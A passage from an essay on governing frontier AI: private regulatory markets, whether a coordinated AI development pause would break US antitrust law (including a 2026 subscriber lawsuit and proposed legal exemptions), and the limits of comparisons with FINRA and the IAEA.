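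Access to the American market would give a US body some reach abroad. Kahn compares this to drug safety, where many countries rely heavily on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration. But a government that builds a model for its own army doesn't need American customers. Kahn's newsletter reports that Moonshot, a Chinese company, had just released a model almost as good as the best American ones, and that China was promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

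Hadfield and Clark argue that their market could work without a treaty. Facial recognition, for example, might have seven private regulators, of which three check the training data, three test the results statistically and one uses panels of ordinary people. One country might license all seven, and another might reject the one that uses panels. A company would pick a regulator licensed wherever it wanted to sell, and each government would keep its own rules. Hadfield and Clark see no reason why China couldn't take part. It has regulated recommendation algorithms since 2021 and chatbots since 2023, often in more technical detail than Western governments.

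This would save exporters a lot of duplicated work and might suit facial recognition well, but it would do much less about dangers that cross borders. If one country licensed careless regulators for models that can help make a virus, other countries would share the risk, and nothing in the scheme would prevent this.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Even if all six claims were true, American competition law might forbid AI companies to make the agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts weigh the good and bad effects of most agreements between competitors (the "rule of reason"). But they treat some kinds, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Sharing test methods or accident reports would probably be legal. A promise to stop developing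 or releasing models looks a lot like a restriction on output.

Felstead tests this on four versions of a pause that the researchers Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023.

| Version | How it works | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company decides for itself to stop when a model proves dangerous | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | Companies promise one another to stop | High, and possibly illegal per se |
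| Shared auditor | Each company promises the same auditor to stop if any company's model fails | Uncertain, because one firm's failure halts the others |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulator orders the pause | None |

The question reached a court in September 2026. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for the industry to slow down together, and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of all paying subscribers. They accept that any one company may slow down for safety, but argue that rivals may not agree to slow down together, because customers would get less for their money. The companies could answer that public statements are not a contract. Felstead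 notes that American courts don't treat it as illegal for rivals to copy one another without an agreement.

Damages could be large because antitrust law triples them. If a court found that a slowdown had cost 20 million subscribers $10 each, the companies would owe $600 million.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes several remedies. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under the act, courts already judge joint research by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit their liability to actual damages. The act excludes restrictions on output, so Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review. Congress could also pass a law like the 2015 one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust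 liability. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue new guidelines to replace those they withdrew in December 2024. Or companies could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance, as the GSMA did.

Guidelines and reviews wouldn't have stopped the September lawsuit, because private plaintiffs can sue whatever the agencies think. The rule of reason might not protect a pause either. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that cheap engineering was dangerous, but the court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. A pause would rest on much the same argument, so its organisers would need a clear exemption or a legal order.

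The companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's suspicion that they want to protect their lead is understandable, since a slowdown that bound everyone would preserve it. A slowdown that bound only the leaders would let others catch up, so it would neither protect the leaders' position nor do much to stop a dangerous model. Thomas's plan avoids the problem because Congress would authorise the cooperation and an agency would supervise it. That kind of legal cover has limits, however, and investors sued the Nasdaq dealers over their private understanding on prices.

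### Where the comparison fails

The older regimes could work slowly. Ship surveyors can leave years between close examinations because steel corrodes at a fairly predictable rate. Internet engineers took about two years to produce an average standard, and the wait put nobody in danger. Hadfield and Clark first released their proposal in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2. By the time a law journal published it in 2026, their list of current models included GPT-5. Thomas would let minor rule changes take effect at once, as FINRA does, which would help with updating tests but not with a new kind of danger that nobody yet knows how to test for. Mueller and Yoo warn against the opposite mistake of standardising too early, as the designers of OSI did.

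The older regimes also governed clearly defined groups of companies, such as those that operated tankers. The set of frontier models, by contrast, changes with every release, and each way of defining it has a flaw. Computing thresholds miss efficient models, revenue thresholds miss free ones, and benchmarks need constant replacement. If the leading companies control the benchmarks, they also decide which of their rivals the rules cover.

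FINRA and the IAEA are also awkward models because neither is an international body that companies designed. FINRA works within one country and is backed by its law. Even so, according to Kahn, FINRA's former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, described large brokerages that find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. A consulting firm found that FINRA labelled no brokerages high-risk in the first year after it gained the power to do so, though at least 13 seemed to qualify.

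States created the IAEA, whose inspectors can weigh plutonium. The agency treats 8 kilograms as the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. An AI model is a computer file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it without changing the original. The chips needed to train large models are bulky and come from few factories, so inspectors could count them, but governments would have to let the inspectors into the data centres.
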